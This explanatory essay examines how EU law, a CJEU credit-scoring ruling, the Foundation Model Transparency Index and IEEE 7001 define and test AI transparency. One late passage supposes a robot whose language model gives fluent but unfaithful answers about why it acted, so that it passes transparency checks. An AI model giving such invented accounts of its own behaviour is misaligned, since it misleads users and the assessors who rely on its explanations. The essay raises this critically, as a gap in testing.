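Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make the operation of high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a hospital, that uses the system in its work.

This is closer to a task specification than to a definition, because it identifies who has to understand what, and for what purpose. A tester could check whether radiologists using the X-ray aid treat an output of 60% as a probability instead of a diagnosis, and whether they stop relying on the aid for patients it was never tested on, such as children. But Article 13 doesn't specify how many radiologists have to get this right, or how serious their mistakes can be before the aid is no longer "sufficiently" transparent.

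Under Recital 72 in the preamble, deployers should also be able to understand how the system works. A radiologist can know what 60% means, and when to distrust it, without knowing how a neural network arrived at the number. The provider of such a network could therefore meet the wording of Article 13 but fall short of the recital.

Providers also have to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 13*, these include the system's intended purpose, accuracy, risks and arrangements for human oversight. An inspector could easily check that a manual covers all of these, but radiologists might still misread it or never open it. Checking only the manual would test disclosure, not whether deployers can interpret the output, which is the article's stated aim.

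Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision a separate right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that software ranked the applicants, that a manager read only the top 20 applications, and that she came 35th mainly because she lacked a required qualification. The article doesn't seem to require an explanation of how the model works internally.

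The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 excludes it. An X-ray aid would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on this list, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis would probably have no right to an explanation under this article.

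An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical impact, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar right. However, that older right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the decision using a system's output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This would provide a practical test of whether an explanation is "meaningful", although BEUC's wording isn't in the article.

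### Delayed rules and missing standards

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably won't have much effect until late 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Both now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus didn't amend Article 86, but the right in that article depends on a system being high-risk, so it is hard to use before the classification rules apply.

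The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU has officially listed. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the provider complies with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others are still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard for what "sufficiently transparent" means.

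The Omnibus warns that without such support, countries might interpret the rules differently. This is evidence against leaving the wording open and expecting companies to manage, but weaker evidence for defining "transparency". Providers were waiting for an accepted way to show that a particular system complied, and a definition in the Act wouldn't have given them one. Nor would it have fixed countries' delays in setting up the authorities that enforce the rules.

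### A ruling on "meaningful information"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what this phrase requires.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

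In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company hadn't told CK enough. When she tried to have that ruling enforced, Vienna's city council refused because it thought the company had already met its obligation. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

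The Court of Justice began with the wording of the law and found that "meaningful" has different shades of meaning across the language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian version relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions importance. The German and English words can refer to either the intelligibility or the value of information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and took them all into account. Unlike the two sides in the COMPAS dispute, it did not have to choose between meanings, because information can be useful, relevant and intelligible at the same time.

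The Court then considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She has to be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

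A company can't satisfy the Court by handing over a complex formula. A detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough either, because it wouldn't be concise or intelligible. Erasmus and colleagues would count both as explanations. A company also can't excuse itself by pointing out that its system is complicated.

The words "actually applied" legally require an explanation to be faithful to the calculation the company used. If the score CK received came from a different calculation than the one behind the refusal, the company has to explain the difference. An explanation that only sounds convincing would not meet the requirement, and a company that relies on a second model to approximate the one it used could be taking a legal risk.

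CK can't tell by herself whether an explanation is faithful, especially if the company treats the details as trade secrets. In that case, the company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which can review it independently and decide how much she can see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this kind of blanket exclusion.

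The Court also suggested that a national court might find it sufficient to explain to someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is similar to a counterfactual explanation, and it suits the purpose because people can use it to see which records are worth checking.

It still leaves the company with choices. Suppose an applicant scores 540 and needs 600. Correcting a mistaken debt would add 40 points and correcting an outdated address 30. If the company changes one item at a time, it can truthfully tell her that neither correction would have changed the result, even though both together would bring her to 610 and get her the contract. An explanation that omitted this would be a poor basis for contesting the decision, so the Court's statement of purpose is a better guide here than its suggested format.

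The ruling doesn't set out a way to measure whether someone has understood an explanation. A judge can decide whether the explanation CK received was intelligible, but a lender with a million customers might want to test its notices before sending them, for example by counting how many planted errors applicants find. The Court didn't ask for such a test, but the results would be relevant to the purpose it gave for the right.

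### Scoring companies on what they publish

Disclosure is the easiest sense of transparency to score, because a tester only has to check what a company has published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It breaks transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company one point for each yes. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used to train its model.

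The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. Companies usually published test results for their models' abilities and risks, but often left out information others would need to check those results, such as how many test questions were also in the training data. They published almost nothing about the environmental or social effects of their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

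The 18-point fall is hard to interpret. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time since the index began in 2023 (Stanford Report, 2025). *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) raised the bar for several indicators and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 13-company average would rise only to about 45, so those two account for about five of the 18 points. The published averages don't show how much of the rest comes from stricter indicators and how much from companies becoming more secretive.

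A single total also doesn't show what a company disclosed. Two companies could each score 40 with no disclosures in common. A researcher studying training data might learn a lot from the first and nothing from the second.

The more basic objection is that a disclosure score need not reflect how well anyone understands a decision. If Dun & Bradstreet published everything about how it built and tested its scoring system, it could score very well on an index like this one, and CK still might not know why she was refused a phone contract. It could also give her an excellent explanation but score badly because it published nothing.

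The index's defenders can reply that it measures companies' openness and doesn't claim to measure understanding. Regulators and researchers can use technical documents that most customers can't, and NIST points out that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is secure or fair. This is a good reply if people read the score only as a measure of openness. But Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argued for transparency partly because it would help consumers understand models' limitations and seek redress. To support that claim, researchers would need to show that readers learn more from the documents of high-scoring companies. They could test this by giving people documents from high-scoring and low-scoring companies and asking whether each model is suitable for a particular job.

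### Different levels for different people

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers autonomous systems such as robots and self-driving cars. It defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of what a system did, in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. It has a separate transparency scale for each group of stakeholders, including users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

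For each group, the levels run from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. These are the levels for users, in simplified form.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of how the system generally behaves, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A way to ask why the system just did something |
| 4 | A way to ask what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user |

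The levels for accident investigators mostly concern recording what the system did, since a reliable log can be more useful to them than an easy-to-follow explanation. Separate scales prevent a manufacturer from making up for a missing log with a good user manual. The chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders* in *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection* explains that EU law also requires different disclosures to authorities, to businesses that build on a system, and to the public.

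A tester can verify most of these levels directly. To check level 3, the tester asks the robot why it stopped and sees whether it answers. But this check is weaker than the standard's definition, because a robot could pass it with a dishonest or useless answer.

Language models have made this gap more important. A manufacturer can now connect a robot to a language model that fluently answers "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if a child ran out?" The robot would appear to meet levels 3 and 4, even if its answers had little to do with the software controlling its wheels. Such answers could also make users overconfident, as GPT-4's did in Hong and Roth's experiment. An assessor would have to compare the robot's answers with what it does, which is harder than checking that it can answer.

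### Open wording and fixed definitions

CK's case shows both the benefit and the drawback of open wording. The judges could apply a general phrase to a credit score without an agreed theory of explanation, and their reading gives CK grounds to reject a bare reference to "equal weighting". But the Court's judgment came more than five years after the first Austrian ruling, in a dispute that began with a €10 phone contract. During that time, companies that wanted to comply had to guess what to tell their customers, while others could offer a sentence about weighting and take the risk of being sued.

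A fixed rule in the GDPR requiring companies to disclose their formula would have been quicker to apply, because any official could have checked whether Dun & Bradstreet had done so. But the company could then have complied by sending CK a formula she couldn't use.

Fixed definitions can also turn out to be unclear. The AI Act originally defined a "safety component" partly as something that fulfils a "safety function", without defining a safety function. Lawmakers decided that this could make too many systems high-risk, so the Omnibus added that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also excluded systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people. The EU made these changes before the high-risk rules that depend on the definition had begun to apply.

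Researchers can borrow the Court's way of reasoning, which was to ask who needs the information and what they must be able to do with it. But they lack the Court's authority to end a disagreement, since its interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts throughout the EU, while two laboratories that disagree about interpretability can both keep publishing.

The AI Act is meant to combine the two approaches. Article 13 states a purpose in open terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to set out detailed ways of meeting it. Standards bodies can revise those details without changing the law. This seems better than relying on either approach alone, provided that the standards test whether deployers can interpret a system's output as well as whether they received a manual. Some of that will be hard to measure. NIST's *Measure*, another part of its framework, sensibly recommends that organisations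 document the characteristics they can't or won't measure. A hospital reading that record would at least know that nobody had tested whether radiologists understood the aid.
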